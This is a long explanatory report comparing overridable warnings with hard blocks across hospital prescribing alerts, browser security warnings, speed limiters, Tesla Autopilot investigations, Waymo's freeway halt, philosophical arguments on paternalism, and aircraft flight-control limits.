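Users sometimes have good reason to override a warning. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a rapid review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, cites an analysis of 23 studies in which override rates ranged from 46 to 96 per cent. Between 29 and 100 per cent of the overrides were appropriate, depending largely on the type of alert. Common reasons were that the patient already tolerated the drugs, no reasonable alternative existed, or the doctor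 planned to monitor the patient.

The override rate alone is not enough to decide between warning and blocking. In an invented example, doctors override 90 of 100 alerts, and 60 per cent of those overrides are appropriate. The doctors have then ignored 54 false alarms and 36 correct warnings. If the ten alerts they heeded were all correct, they heeded only 10 of 46 correct warnings, or 22 per cent. A block would catch the other 36 mistakes but would also stop 54 good prescriptions.

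Better-aimed alerts could improve that trade-off. The same rapid review describes a test of two commercial systems on the same patients. The one that drew on each patient's own records gave 93 per cent fewer alerts and was also better at catching real problems. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* describes alerts, designed with users' input, that appeared when a prescription for a newer family of blood thinners departed from the drug's label. Incomplete data caused false alerts in only 16 of 243 cases. Prescribers changed 83 of the 243 orders (34 per cent) and went ahead with the rest. That share is somewhat higher than in the NSAID trial, although the drugs differ.

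### Alert fatigue

The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, in which people respond less to alerts because they receive so many. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two possible causes. Under cognitive overload, clinicians have too little time or attention to pick out the alerts that matter. Under desensitisation, they respond less to a particular alert as they get used to it. Designers can address overload by reducing the number of uninformative alerts, and desensitisation by retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

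Ancker and colleagues examined three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 1,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. More than a quarter of the reminders were repeats to the same clinician about the same patient within a year.

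Clinicians became 30 per cent less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional one they received per visit. If that ratio held, three extra reminders would cut acceptance to about a third of its former level (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). Acceptance also fell by 10 per cent for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients or visits did not affect acceptance.

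These results fit overload better than desensitisation. The researchers also followed six newly introduced reminders and found no steady decline in acceptance. Desensitisation may still occur elsewhere. In another study they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks. The researchers did not randomise the number of reminders, so some of the apparent effect may reflect differences between clinicians or their patients.

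Clinicians accepted fewer than 1 per cent of the drug alerts overall, so the acceptance rate had almost no room to fall further.

The rapid review rates the evidence for alert fatigue as very weak, although it left out many observational studies. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians complained of alerts that appeared at the wrong moment, such as when they had opened a patient's chart for another purpose. Others felt little fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them. People can therefore ignore warnings without being tired of them, which would not show up in a survey about fatigue alone.

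If overload is the main reason people ignore warnings, each new warning makes the existing ones less effective. A designer who judges a warning only by its own hits and false alarms will add too many warnings. AI agents that keep asking for approval could run into the same problem.

### Browser warnings

Web browsers show warnings to far more people than hospital software does. A browser shows one when it cannot verify a site's security certificate, the file used to confirm the site's identity. An attacker may be intercepting the connection, or the site's owner may simply have let the certificate expire. Browsers also warn about sites that spread malicious software or steal passwords.

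In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Firefox users continued past about a tenth of the warnings about malicious software and password theft, and Chrome users past about a quarter. Few hospitals get people to heed their warnings this often. Users continued past a third of certificate warnings in Firefox and 70.2 per cent in Chrome. Design may explain much of that gap, but Firefox also let people store an exception for a site, so they did not see the same warning again after dismissing it.

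In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt and colleagues (2015) redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to help people understand it better. The redesign failed at that, but nearly 30 per cent more users chose the safe option. The researchers attributed the increase to visual cues that favoured that option. By the rule for choosing between warnings and blocks, this is a mixed success. If users comply more without understanding more, they probably obey more false alarms as well as more real ones, and the warning works more like a weak block.

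Sunshine and colleagues (2009), in *Crying Wolf*, tested browser security warnings in a laboratory and found that too many people took risks under every design, including the researchers' own improved ones. They suggested that browsers drop many of these warnings, blocking unsafe connections outright and showing no warning in harmless cases.

Browsers now block users from continuing to some sites when the connection is not secure. Under HTTP Strict Transport Security, a 2012 internet standard, a site's owner can tell browsers to accept only secure connections. If the site's certificate then fails, the browser shows an error page with no button to continue. The owner requests this block in advance and commits to keeping the certificate valid, which should make false alarms rarer. When a false alarm does occur, the visitor cannot fix it and has to wait for the owner. The share of users who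 continue past this page is zero by design, but that figure does not measure how many gave up and how many tried another browser that had never received the site's instruction.

### Speed limiters

Intelligent speed assistance lets researchers compare a warning, an overridable limit and a block for the same behaviour, speeding. The system checks a car's speed against the legal limit, which it gets from a digital map, a camera that reads road signs, or both. An advisory system displays the limit and warns the driver. An overridable limiter holds the car at the limit unless the driver deliberately overrides it, for example by pressing the accelerator harder. A non-overridable limiter holds the car at the limit whatever the driver does.

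Carsten's *The Science Behind Intelligent Speed Assistance* estimates how far each design would reduce injury accidents in Great Britain for the vehicles that have it. Carsten and Tate's *Intelligent speed adaptation* (2005) gave earlier estimates, and their conference paper from the same project, *Intelligent Speed Adaptation*, breaks these down by design. The conference paper's middle category is slightly different, because the driver switches the limiter on and off.

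| Design | Carsten | Carsten and Tate, ordinary limits | Carsten and Tate, limits that also fall in bad weather or after incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 2.7% | 10% | 13% |
| Overridable limiter | 12.0% | 10% | 18% |
| Non-overridable limiter | 28.9% | 20% | 36% |

The earlier estimates are larger for advice, but with ordinary limits they are smaller for both kinds of limiter. The non-overridable limiter performs much better than the alternatives in every column. How much an overridable limiter adds to advice is far less certain, with estimates ranging from no gain to more than a fourfold gain.

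Carsten derived these figures by combining the speeds that drivers would choose with published models of how speed affects risk, not by counting crashes. Under one such model, the power model, multiplying the average speed on a road by r multiplies injury accidents by roughly r², serious ones by r³ and fatal ones by r⁴. A 5 per cent cut in speed would then prevent about 10 per cent of injury accidents and 19 per cent of fatal ones. The model also fits Carsten's estimate that a non-overridable limiter would halve fatal crashes. If injury accidents fall to 0.711 of their former number, fatal ones should fall to about 0.711², or 0.51.

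Carsten and Tate assumed that each 1 km/h reduction in average speed prevents 3 per cent of accidents. For the non-overridable limiter, they added the effect of eliminating the highest speeds, using the formula y = 0.0139x² + 0.0140x, where y is relative risk and x is the difference between a car's speed and the average in miles per hour. By this formula, a car 20 mph from the average has nearly four times the risk of one 10 mph from it, so slowing a few very fast cars prevents many crashes. They also assumed that the limiter works and that nobody bypasses it.

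Field trials support the ranking as far as speed is concerned. Lai and Carsten's *What benefit does Intelligent Speed Adaptation ISA deliver* reports on British trials between 2004 and 2006, in which an overridable limiter reduced excessive speeding and made speeds more uniform. All 79 drivers could override the limiter, so the trials do not directly test the estimate for a block.

*New NCAP Test and Assessment Protocols for Speed Assistance Systems* (Schram, Williams and colleagues) summarises trials in other countries. In Sweden, where about 5,000 cars took part, average speed fell by 3 to 4 km/h and journeys took no longer. A Dutch review found reductions of 2 to 7 km/h, and systems that intervene did better than those that only advise. But a Dutch study of non-overridable limiters found signs that drivers followed the car ahead more closely, which could cancel some of the benefit. The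 2005 estimates assumed that drivers would not change their behaviour in this way.

An Australian study that Schram and colleagues cite predicted that advice alone could prevent 20 per cent of casualty crashes in government fleets, over seven times Carsten's figure. People driving an employer's car may pay more attention to advice than private motorists do. The researchers also worked on low-level speeding, which is common in Australia and which a reminder might easily correct.

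European law requires new cars to have speed assistance, but does not require it to stop drivers from speeding. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical rules. The requirement took effect in July 2022 for new models and July 2024 for all new cars (European Road Safety Charter, *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe*). Drivers must be able to override every type of system and switch it off for the rest of the journey (ETSC, *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published*). The rule has no legal force in the United Kingdom (Auto Express, *Speed limiters now required on all new cars*), though makers have tended to fit the systems there anyway.

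BVRLA's *Mandatory measures on new cars from July* (2024) lists four kinds of feedback that carmakers can choose from: a staged sound warning, a staged vibration, resistance in the accelerator pedal, and control of the car's speed. A car that only chimes and a car that keeps itself to the speed limit both comply, even though Carsten's estimates for advice and for an overridable limiter differ more than fourfold. The benefit will also depend on how many drivers dislike the system enough to switch it off.

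### Why the harms of blocks are easy to miss

Blocks generally change behaviour more than warnings do, in hospitals and probably on the road. The harms blocks cause are rarer than these changes in behaviour, and researchers measure them less often. In the warfarin trial, four delays followed 194 near-blocks, a rate of about 2 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 5 per cent. At 2 per cent, a study would need about 150 blocks to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one delay. If the harm followed one block in a thousand, the study would need about 3,000 blocks.

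Studies also need to check for harm to patients. HealthExec reports that the ethics board allowed the warfarin trial only on the condition that the researchers monitored what happened to patients. Most studies of alerts do not follow patients beyond the prescription, and 84 per cent of those that Bell and colleagues reviewed did not report patient outcomes. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* adds that evidence on benefits and harms generally comes from different studies in different settings, which makes the net benefit hard to estimate.

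Similarly, the speed models count a driver who needs a burst of speed to finish overtaking, but can't get it, only as a driver who kept to the limit. Carsten and Tate mention a possible compromise, a limiter that lets drivers exceed the limit a fixed number of times in a given time or distance. Drivers would then have to save their overrides for when they mattered, and a log of the overrides would show where the limiter was hindering them.

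## Foreseeable misuse of driver assistance

Level 2 driver assistance demands more of its users than a prescribing alert or a speed limiter does, because they must watch the road the whole time the system is steering. The best-documented case is Tesla's Autopilot, which combines cruise control that adapts to the car ahead with Autosteer, a function that keeps the car in its lane. Tesla's owner's manual restricted Autosteer to certain roads and to attentive drivers, but the car let people use it on almost any road with clear lane markings.

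### Misuse that a maker can expect

Foreseeable misuse is use that breaks the maker's instructions in a way the maker could have expected. It includes misuse by drivers who mean no harm or don't know about the instructions. It also includes misuse the maker never thought of, as long as ordinary human behaviour made it predictable.

Similarly, under American vehicle safety law, an unreasonable risk can count as a safety defect even if it comes from owners' abuse, as long as the abuse is reasonably foreseeable. NHTSA explained this in *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the report on its first Autopilot investigation, and added that drivers ought to read the manual but often don't, so makers must design for inattentive drivers. Courts face a related question when deciding who should pay for a crash, as in Benavides v. Tesla, a lawsuit over a fatal Autopilot crash.

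Misuse of Autopilot easily meets the test of foreseeability. NHTSA ordered Tesla to explain what misuse it had considered. The agency concluded from the reply that Tesla's engineers had considered drivers who stop paying attention, fall asleep, use the system on unsuitable roads or wrongly believe that Autosteer is on.

A carmaker such as Tesla that foresees a misuse must still decide whether to warn drivers, monitor them or block the system. In January 2017, NHTSA judged that Tesla's warnings and monitoring had dealt with any unreasonable risk. Seven years later, after hundreds of crashes, the agency found them too weak.

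A misuse can also become foreseeable after a product goes on sale. TTNews' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate* reports that Tesla drivers have been caught riding in the back seat while the car drove down a California highway. An engineer might not have predicted this before the launch, but could hardly have ruled it out once drivers had done it.

### The Williston crash

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a truck that had turned left across its path without giving way, killing the car's driver. The car was travelling at 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit, and went under the trailer without braking. Tesla had not designed Autopilot or the automatic brakes to recognise crossing traffic, and no other maker that NHTSA asked had done so. The NTSB calculated in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) that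 the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds.

Tesla gave its drivers several kinds of warning. They had to accept an agreement before first using Autosteer, and a message reminded them to keep their hands on the wheel each time they turned it on. The car then monitored the driver by measuring small forces on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a while, it displayed "Hold Steering Wheel", then sounded a chime, then a louder one. If the driver still did nothing, it displayed a last message and slowed to a stop in its lane.

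Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. In that time the car displayed the first message seven times and went on to the first chime six times. It never reached the louder chime, because the driver always touched the wheel first. By the measure used for hospital alerts, he heeded every warning. Yet the car detected his hands for a total of only 25 seconds, about 1 per cent of the time Autopilot was on, with one gap of nearly six minutes. Touching the wheel kept the warnings from escalating, but it was a poor measure of attention.

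None of these warnings concerned the type of road. The manual stated that Autosteer was for highways that cars enter and leave only by ramps. The driver had used it on State Road 24, which has two lanes and no central divider, and then on US-27A, a divided highway with ordinary junctions, including the one where he died.

The car's software classed State Road 24 as "non-preferred" because the road had no divider, and limited the car there to 5 mph above the speed limit. It classed US-27A as "preferred", so Autopilot could have gone up to 90 mph there. Tesla could have used the same classification to decide whether Autopilot would start at all.

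But a block would only have helped if Tesla had drawn the boundary in the right place. Enforcing the manual's restriction to roads with ramps would have kept Autopilot from working on US-27A, while enforcing the software's "preferred" category would have left it available at the crash site. Even the manual was ambiguous. One sentence allowed Autosteer on "highways and limited-access roads", and NTSB board member Christopher Hart pointed out that US-27A is arguably a highway. Engineers who program a block have to choose one meaning rather than leave drivers to interpret a vague instruction, well or badly.

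The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention from relying too much on the automation. It also said Autopilot's design contributed by letting the driver stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance.

### The NTSB's recommendations and the makers' replies

In September 2017 the NTSB recommended that Tesla, Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo build in safeguards to limit driver assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to check that the automakers had done so. IIHS had already argued that driving automation should enforce its own operational design domain and not rely on users to respect it.

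In a separate recommendation, the NTSB asked the same makers for better ways to sense whether a driver is paying attention, because people can touch a steering wheel without looking at the road. It noted that Cadillac's 2018 CT6 would track the driver's head with a small camera on the steering column.

Hart gave further reasons to expect misuse. Very few car owners read the manual, and even fewer borrowers do. Those who read it may forget what it says, and drivers impressed by the system may test how far they can push it. Hart concluded that makers should not leave the decision to the driver.

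He was also troubled that Autopilot's last resort is to stop in its lane when a driver fails to respond. On a fast road, other vehicles may hit the stopped car, and their drivers get no warning signs like those ahead of roadworks. Hart doubted that makers should offer such a system without a "graceful exit". The problem is much smaller when a system prevents the driver from turning it on, since the driver is then still driving.

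The NTSB cannot compel automakers to act. TTNews reports that the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, in October 2021 to complain that the company had not officially responded in four years. The other five automakers had replied and described what they would do, though their replies don't prove that every later model enforced its limits. Tesla had meanwhile told the NTSB that drivers decide where a Level 2 system may operate.

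After another crash, in Mountain View, California, the NTSB also recommended in 2020 that federal agencies set a performance standard for driver monitoring, require such monitoring, and examine Autopilot for defects. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists these recommendations and notes that the United States has no performance standards for partial automation.

### The crashes that NHTSA reviewed

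NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 after 12 crashes in which Teslas using driver assistance hit parked police and fire vehicles. It expanded the investigation in June 2022 under the number EA22002 and closed it in April 2024. By then it had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use.

NHTSA set aside 489 of the crashes it reviewed, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. It sorted the other 467 into three groups (*Autopilot System Driver Controls*, 2024).

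| Type of crash | Crashes | Deaths | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 211 | 14 | The Tesla hit something that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard |
| Unnoticed switch-off | 111 | 0 | The driver's steering turned Autosteer off, cruise control stayed on, and the car left the road |
| Low grip | 145 | 0 | The car lost grip, for example on a wet road, and left the road |

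NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives more detail on the frontal crashes. In 109 of them, investigators could estimate how long the hazard had been visible.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In 59 cases, or 54 per cent, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to react. A car at 70 mph travels more than 150 metres in that time. Investigators could also determine how the driver responded in 135 incidents. In 82 per cent of these, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

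These figures don't measure how much Autopilot contributed to the crashes. The investigators worked backwards from each collision, so they knew which hazard to look for. NHTSA also didn't publish comparable figures for people driving without assistance, who sometimes hit clearly visible objects too.

Stronger evidence comes from NHTSA's finding that these drivers crashed even though they met Tesla's criteria for driver engagement. The driver at Williston had likewise touched the wheel each time the car gave a prompt. Obeying the same warnings more closely would not have helped much.

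### Weak monitoring and permissive operation

NHTSA's central finding was that Autopilot's checks on driver attention were too weak for a system that took over much of the driving, was easy to switch on and worked in many places. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier compared with other makers of Level 2 systems. It also thought the name "Autopilot" could lead people to trust the system too much, whereas competitors preferred words such as "assist".

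When drivers tried to adjust the steering themselves, Autopilot resisted and then turned Autosteer off, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested paused their steering and resumed it automatically. Tesla's design could discourage drivers from helping to steer, and those who did might not realise they were now steering alone. This design helps to explain the 111 crashes that followed an unnoticed switch-off. NHTSA analysed 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened less than five seconds after the switch-off. A block that takes effect during a drive would create the same danger unless the driver noticed it at once.

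In a simple model, which is not NHTSA's, the risks from permissive operation and weak monitoring multiply. Let s be the number of situations per million miles that the system cannot handle, and d the share of them in which the driver isn't watching. The crash rate is then about s × d per million miles. With invented values of s = 20 and d = 0.05, there is one crash per million miles. Limiting the system to easier roads might halve s, and better monitoring might halve d. Either change would cut the rate to 0.5, and both together would cut it to 0.25.

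In this model, a maker can correct the mismatch by restricting where the system works, monitoring drivers more closely, or both. NHTSA's finding therefore supports stronger controls but does not show that a location limit is the best one. Such a limit would also help less if drivers relaxed more on easy roads, because d would rise as s fell.

A location limit would have helped in some of the crashes. In March 2023 a Tesla hit a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina. That July, another hit a turning truck on a rural highway with cross traffic in Warrenton, Virginia, in a fatal crash much like the one at Williston. If Tesla had restricted Autopilot to roads with entry and exit ramps, it would probably not have been available in either place.

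Such a limit would not have helped when a driver looked away on a motorway as the car approached a parked fire engine. It would not have prevented use on wet roads either. Tesla recommended against using Autopilot in slippery conditions, but a system that enforced this would need to judge the road's grip, which it can't do from a map.

NHTSA's published tables for EA22002 do not include a breakdown of the crashes by road type, so they give no estimate of how many a location limit would have prevented. As a rough guide, a little over half of the crashes NHTSA reviewed in the 2017 investigation had happened on highways, although a US highway can have junctions, as US-27A does.

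### Lockouts for inattention

Tesla's first major change after the Williston crash was a lockout, released in September 2016, that suspended Autopilot when a driver repeatedly failed to respond properly to warnings. NHTSA called this a "strike out" strategy. In this report's terms, it is a temporary block triggered by the driver's behaviour rather than by the road.

The NTSB's report describes the rule in two different ways. In one version, three alerts make Autosteer unavailable for an hour or until the driver restarts the car. In the other, any three warnings disable Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The Williston driver received seven visual warnings, six of them followed by a chime, so the lockout would probably have taken effect before he reached the truck. But he might have touched the wheel more often to avoid the lockout, or stopped and restarted the car.

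The new software's shorter warning intervals would not have been enough by themselves. The driver's last action was to raise the cruising speed, 1 minute and 51 seconds before the crash. At that speed on a preferred road, the new software gave its first warning after two or three minutes without hands on the wheel. If raising the speed reset the timer, that warning would have come after the crash.

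A United Nations rule on lane-keeping systems, which the NTSB expected to take effect in early 2018, was much stricter. It required a visual warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and a controlled shutdown after a minute. Counted from the driver's last action, the warning would have come 96 seconds before the crash and the shutdown 51 seconds before.

An advantage of lockouts over location limits is that they affect only drivers who have already ignored warnings or needed too many. They also give other drivers a reason to respond promptly to warnings. But a lockout's effectiveness depends on how well the car monitors attention. If it monitors the driver's hands instead of their eyes, an inattentive driver can avoid a lockout by occasionally tugging the wheel.

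### The recall and its remedy

In December 2023 Tesla recalled every car in the United States with Autopilot, about two million. It acknowledged that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The recall (23V838) was meant to make driver warnings more effective, tighten controls on driver engagement and reduce confusion about whether Autosteer was on.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had applied the remedy to 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars by the end of 2025. That is nearly 99 per cent, which is high for a recall, but it does not measure whether drivers paid more attention.

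On the day it closed EA22002, NHTSA opened a query, RQ24009, into whether the recall's remedy had worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (NHTSA, 2024) cites 20 further crashes and the agency's preliminary tests of cars with the remedy. Tesla had also told NHTSA that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could readily reverse it. The query covers inattention, confusion and use in environments the system was not designed for.

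Careful drivers are more likely than impatient ones to use an optional safeguard, so it is likely to miss the people who need it most. That may be acceptable when the risk falls mainly on the person choosing, but it is harder to justify for a car that could hit a child beside a school bus. The 20 crashes don't show that the remedy failed, because even a good remedy would leave some crashes and NHTSA gave no mileage to compare them with. The query still appears to be open in December 2026, with no sign of a published result.

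NHTSA's separate investigation into Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in poor visibility is further along. In March 2026 it became an engineering analysis, a stage that typically comes before any recall. Knobloch reports in *Tesla's remote control function* that the investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles. It also appears to be still open, and the last known step is NHTSA's July request to Tesla for data.

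This investigation has already shown that warnings can fail at the same time as the driving software when both depend on the same sensors. While reviewing Tesla's responses, NHTSA found more crashes with missing or late alerts. In each of them, the software had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

### Why there is no reliable crash rate

A crash rate requires a full count of crashes and of the miles driven with the system on. NHTSA could not get a full count of Autopilot crashes. Tesla's cars report crashes over the mobile network, so a report fails if there is no signal or the crash damages the antenna. Tesla also receives data mainly for crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police. If the same share applied to Autopilot crashes, there would be five to six crashes in total for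 every one in which an airbag deployed.

Comparing makers by their number of reported crashes would also be unfair, because most of Tesla's competitors rely on customers to tell them about crashes. A maker with better data could look more dangerous because it learns of more crashes. NHTSA therefore based its comparison partly on the circumstances of each crash, such as how long the hazard had been visible.

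In 2017 NHTSA calculated that crashes in which airbags deployed had fallen by almost 40 per cent per mile after Tesla installed Autosteer. This could not show whether using Autosteer was safe, because the calculation included all miles driven before and after installation, whether or not Autopilot was on.

The newer records still have gaps. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying Full Self-Driving crashes, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (November 2026) describes the crashes, in which one of the systems was reportedly on, and questions how much the public can learn from redacted federal records. The available evidence can show that people misuse these systems in predictable ways, but not whether the systems, misuse included,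 cause more crashes than they prevent.

### When there is no driver to warn

Driverless cars cannot rely on warnings instead of enforced limits, because they have no driver to warn. A passenger in the back of a Waymo taxi has no duty to watch the road and may not know how to drive. If the car leaves the conditions it was designed for, the car or its operator has to act.

A limit can become broader when a car can't reliably recognise a narrower one, as happened with Waymo's freeway service. California banned the service in November 2026 after the incidents in construction closures and another involving highway patrol cars. Most stretches of freeway have no construction on a given day, but Waymo's cars had repeatedly failed to stay out of closures, while any car with a map can avoid freeways.

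Waymo then went further than California required and stopped its freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). It had offered them in five areas, including Phoenix and Miami (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Its taxis kept running on ordinary streets, so passengers could still use the service but lost a faster route.

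Waymo's crash rate is much easier to calculate than Autopilot's because the system drives every driverless mile. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* describes an independent study of roughly 50 million such miles. Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is strong evidence for the service's overall safety, but an average over all roads can hide a serious problem in a rare setting such as a construction closure.

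California's restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Only a third party can lift this block, and its value depends on how well that party tests the correction. California's earlier restriction, imposed after the incidents in May, did not prevent the later incidents.

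## Autonomy and the final say

Waymo's passengers have no say in whether their car takes a freeway, but Tesla drivers choose where to switch on Autopilot, and Tesla has argued that this choice belongs to the driver. If Tesla is right, carmakers may have to respect the choice even when blocking Autopilot would prevent more injuries than warning the driver.

1. A competent adult may take informed risks with their own interests.
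2. A warning gives the user the information they need to decide.
3. A block overrides the user's decision.

If all three hold, a maker who blocks a system for the user's own good wrongs the user and should warn instead.

### Risks to oneself and to others

The first premise goes back to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which holds that society may use power over a competent adult only to protect other people. In *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin starts from this principle and finds two arguments for it in Mill, one about the consequences of interfering and one about the value of free choice itself. The argument from consequences supports only a presumption against interfering, which strong enough evidence could overcome. Even the argument from free choice allows some exceptions. For instance, Mill would not let people sell themselves into slavery, because they would be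 giving up their freedom to choose.

Modern liberals make both arguments too. Arneson's encyclopedia article *Paternalism* (1998) describes the objections that paternalism does more harm than good in the long run and that it violates a right to autonomy whatever its results. Evidence about accidents is relevant only to the first objection. A driver who claims a right to risk their own life can accept Carsten's estimate that speed limiters that drivers can't override would halve fatal crashes, and still object to having one.

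But that right covers only the driver's own life. Suppose going on is worth b to the user and has probability p of causing an accident that does harm s to the user and t to other people. A purely selfish user who understands the warning perfectly will go on whenever b > ps. If harm to others also counts, the user should go on only when b > p(s + t).

Suppose a drone flight near an airport is worth $20 to its operator and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting an aircraft. A collision would cost the operator a $1,000 drone and other people $50 million. The operator's expected loss is one cent, while everyone else's is $500. A clearer warning wouldn't change a selfish operator's mind, because the operator already understands the risk. Most people care somewhat about strangers, which narrows the gap, but probably not by a factor of 50,000.

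A block that protects other people isn't paternalistic, so the autonomy argument doesn't count against it. It may still be a bad block if it has too many false alarms.

### Users who have not understood

In Mill's best-known example, someone is about to walk onto a damaged bridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002), also by Dworkin, uses a version in which nobody can explain the danger because the walker speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold the walker back, but only to find out whether they know about the damage. If they know and still want to cross, the soft paternalist believes they must be free to go, while a hard paternalist would sometimes stop them anyway.

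The philosopher Joel Feinberg favoured soft paternalism. He held that when someone's choice isn't fully voluntary, others may step in to inform them or point out a mistake in their reasoning, but must then respect a voluntary decision. The closest equivalent in a product is a stop that the user can override. The system pauses until the user shows that they understand the danger, then does as they ask.

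Pressing "I understand" is poor evidence that a user understands a warning. Chrome's redesigned certificate warning made more people choose the safe option without helping them understand the threat. A steering assistant could ask the driver to pick out what the system can't detect on this road, though drivers would soon memorize the answer. Sometimes there is no time to inform the user. When Full Self-Driving alerted drivers just before impact, they were in much the same position as the walker on the bridge, and a soft paternalist could accept a block in such cases.

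The encyclopedia also distinguishes mistakes about facts from mistakes about values. One driver in the village may believe that the assistant can find the worn centre line, while another may know that it can't and enjoy the risk. A weak paternalist would correct the first driver but wouldn't interfere with the second for that driver's own safety. The car can't easily tell them apart, since both press the same button.

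The philosopher Sarah Conly (2013) goes further in *Why Paternalism Is Justified*, arguing that everyone has cognitive biases that lead them to choose badly, and that helping people sometimes means coercing them. According to a review of her book, *Against autonomy* (2014), her paternalism concerns only means, so the government would help people reach their own goals but not choose those goals for them. She also thinks more information generally doesn't correct errors caused by these biases, according to a critical review from the Future of Freedom Foundation. If she is right, the second premise fails even for clear warnings. A driver may know exactly how often such trips end in a crash and still believe they won't crash.

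To apply Conly's argument to a product, a designer would need evidence that users who ignore its warnings are defeating their own aims. Override rates can't provide this, because many users who override a warning have good reason to, as the hospital studies found.

It also matters who coerces. In *Against Autonomy*, Conly relies on a democratically elected government, because weaknesses that everyone shares give no group a right to rule the others. A carmaker's engineers have the same biases as its customers, and voters can't remove them. Her argument therefore supports a law that requires blocks better than it supports a maker that adds them voluntarily. However, customers can leave a maker more easily than they can leave a country.

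People can also agree to a block in advance. Someone who knows they discount future harm might accept being forced to wear a seat belt, and a driver who knows they get overconfident might turn on a lockout they can't lift until the trip ends. Such consent avoids the objection from autonomy, but as with Tesla's optional safeguards, the people who volunteer may be the ones who need it least.

### Withholding a tool

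A maker can challenge the third premise by pointing out that declining to provide a service coerces nobody. Dworkin's definition of paternalism in the encyclopedia helps test this reply. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing or omitting something if the act or omission interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy, Y has not consented, and X's only reason is to benefit Y.

The maker's reply is that the limit may not interfere with the driver's liberty. In Dworkin's example, a father distrusts one child's judgement about money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling to spend in the child's interest. It is unclear whether the father has interfered with the child's liberty, because the child had no legal claim to the money. The driver likewise had no legal claim to an assistant that works in the village.

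The reply is weaker once the customer has paid. If a software update removes a function the owner bought and relies on, the maker has taken something that belonged to the owner. A limit disclosed before the sale doesn't raise this problem, because the buyer could have gone elsewhere. The reply fails completely when the software controls a machine the person is already depending on, such as an aircraft.

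Limits can also serve purposes other than protecting the user. The Air Line Pilots Association's *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (1999) describes an airline that capped each engine on its Airbus A319s at 22,000 pounds of thrust, although the aircraft's certification allowed 23,500. Pilots could not get the extra thrust even in an emergency. The association explains that operators set such caps to save fuel and make engines last longer. The cap wasn't paternalistic, since nobody imposed it for the pilot's good, but the association still had reason to object.

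A law could require makers to build in a block. If the law exists only to protect users, the encyclopedia calls it impure paternalism, because it restricts one group, the makers, to protect another. A ban on making cigarettes would be another example. A rule that keeps driver assistance off village streets also protects pedestrians, so it doesn't need a paternalistic justification.

### Hard and soft limits in aircraft

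Pilots have argued about systems that block their commands since Airbus introduced the A320 in 1988. The A320 is fly-by-wire, meaning that computers process the pilot's commands and move the control surfaces. In their ordinary mode, which Airbus calls "normal law", the computers keep the pilot from exceeding set limits on speed, pitch, bank and load factor. They also limit the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, because the wing stalls if that angle gets too steep.

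In normal law, the Airbus flight controls keep the load factor, the ratio of lift to weight, from exceeding 2.5 g, however hard the pilot pulls. Pilots call this a hard limit, and this report calls it a block. Boeing gave its fly-by-wire 777 soft limits, which this report calls overridable stops. The controls get heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, and the pilot receives warnings, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can go past it.

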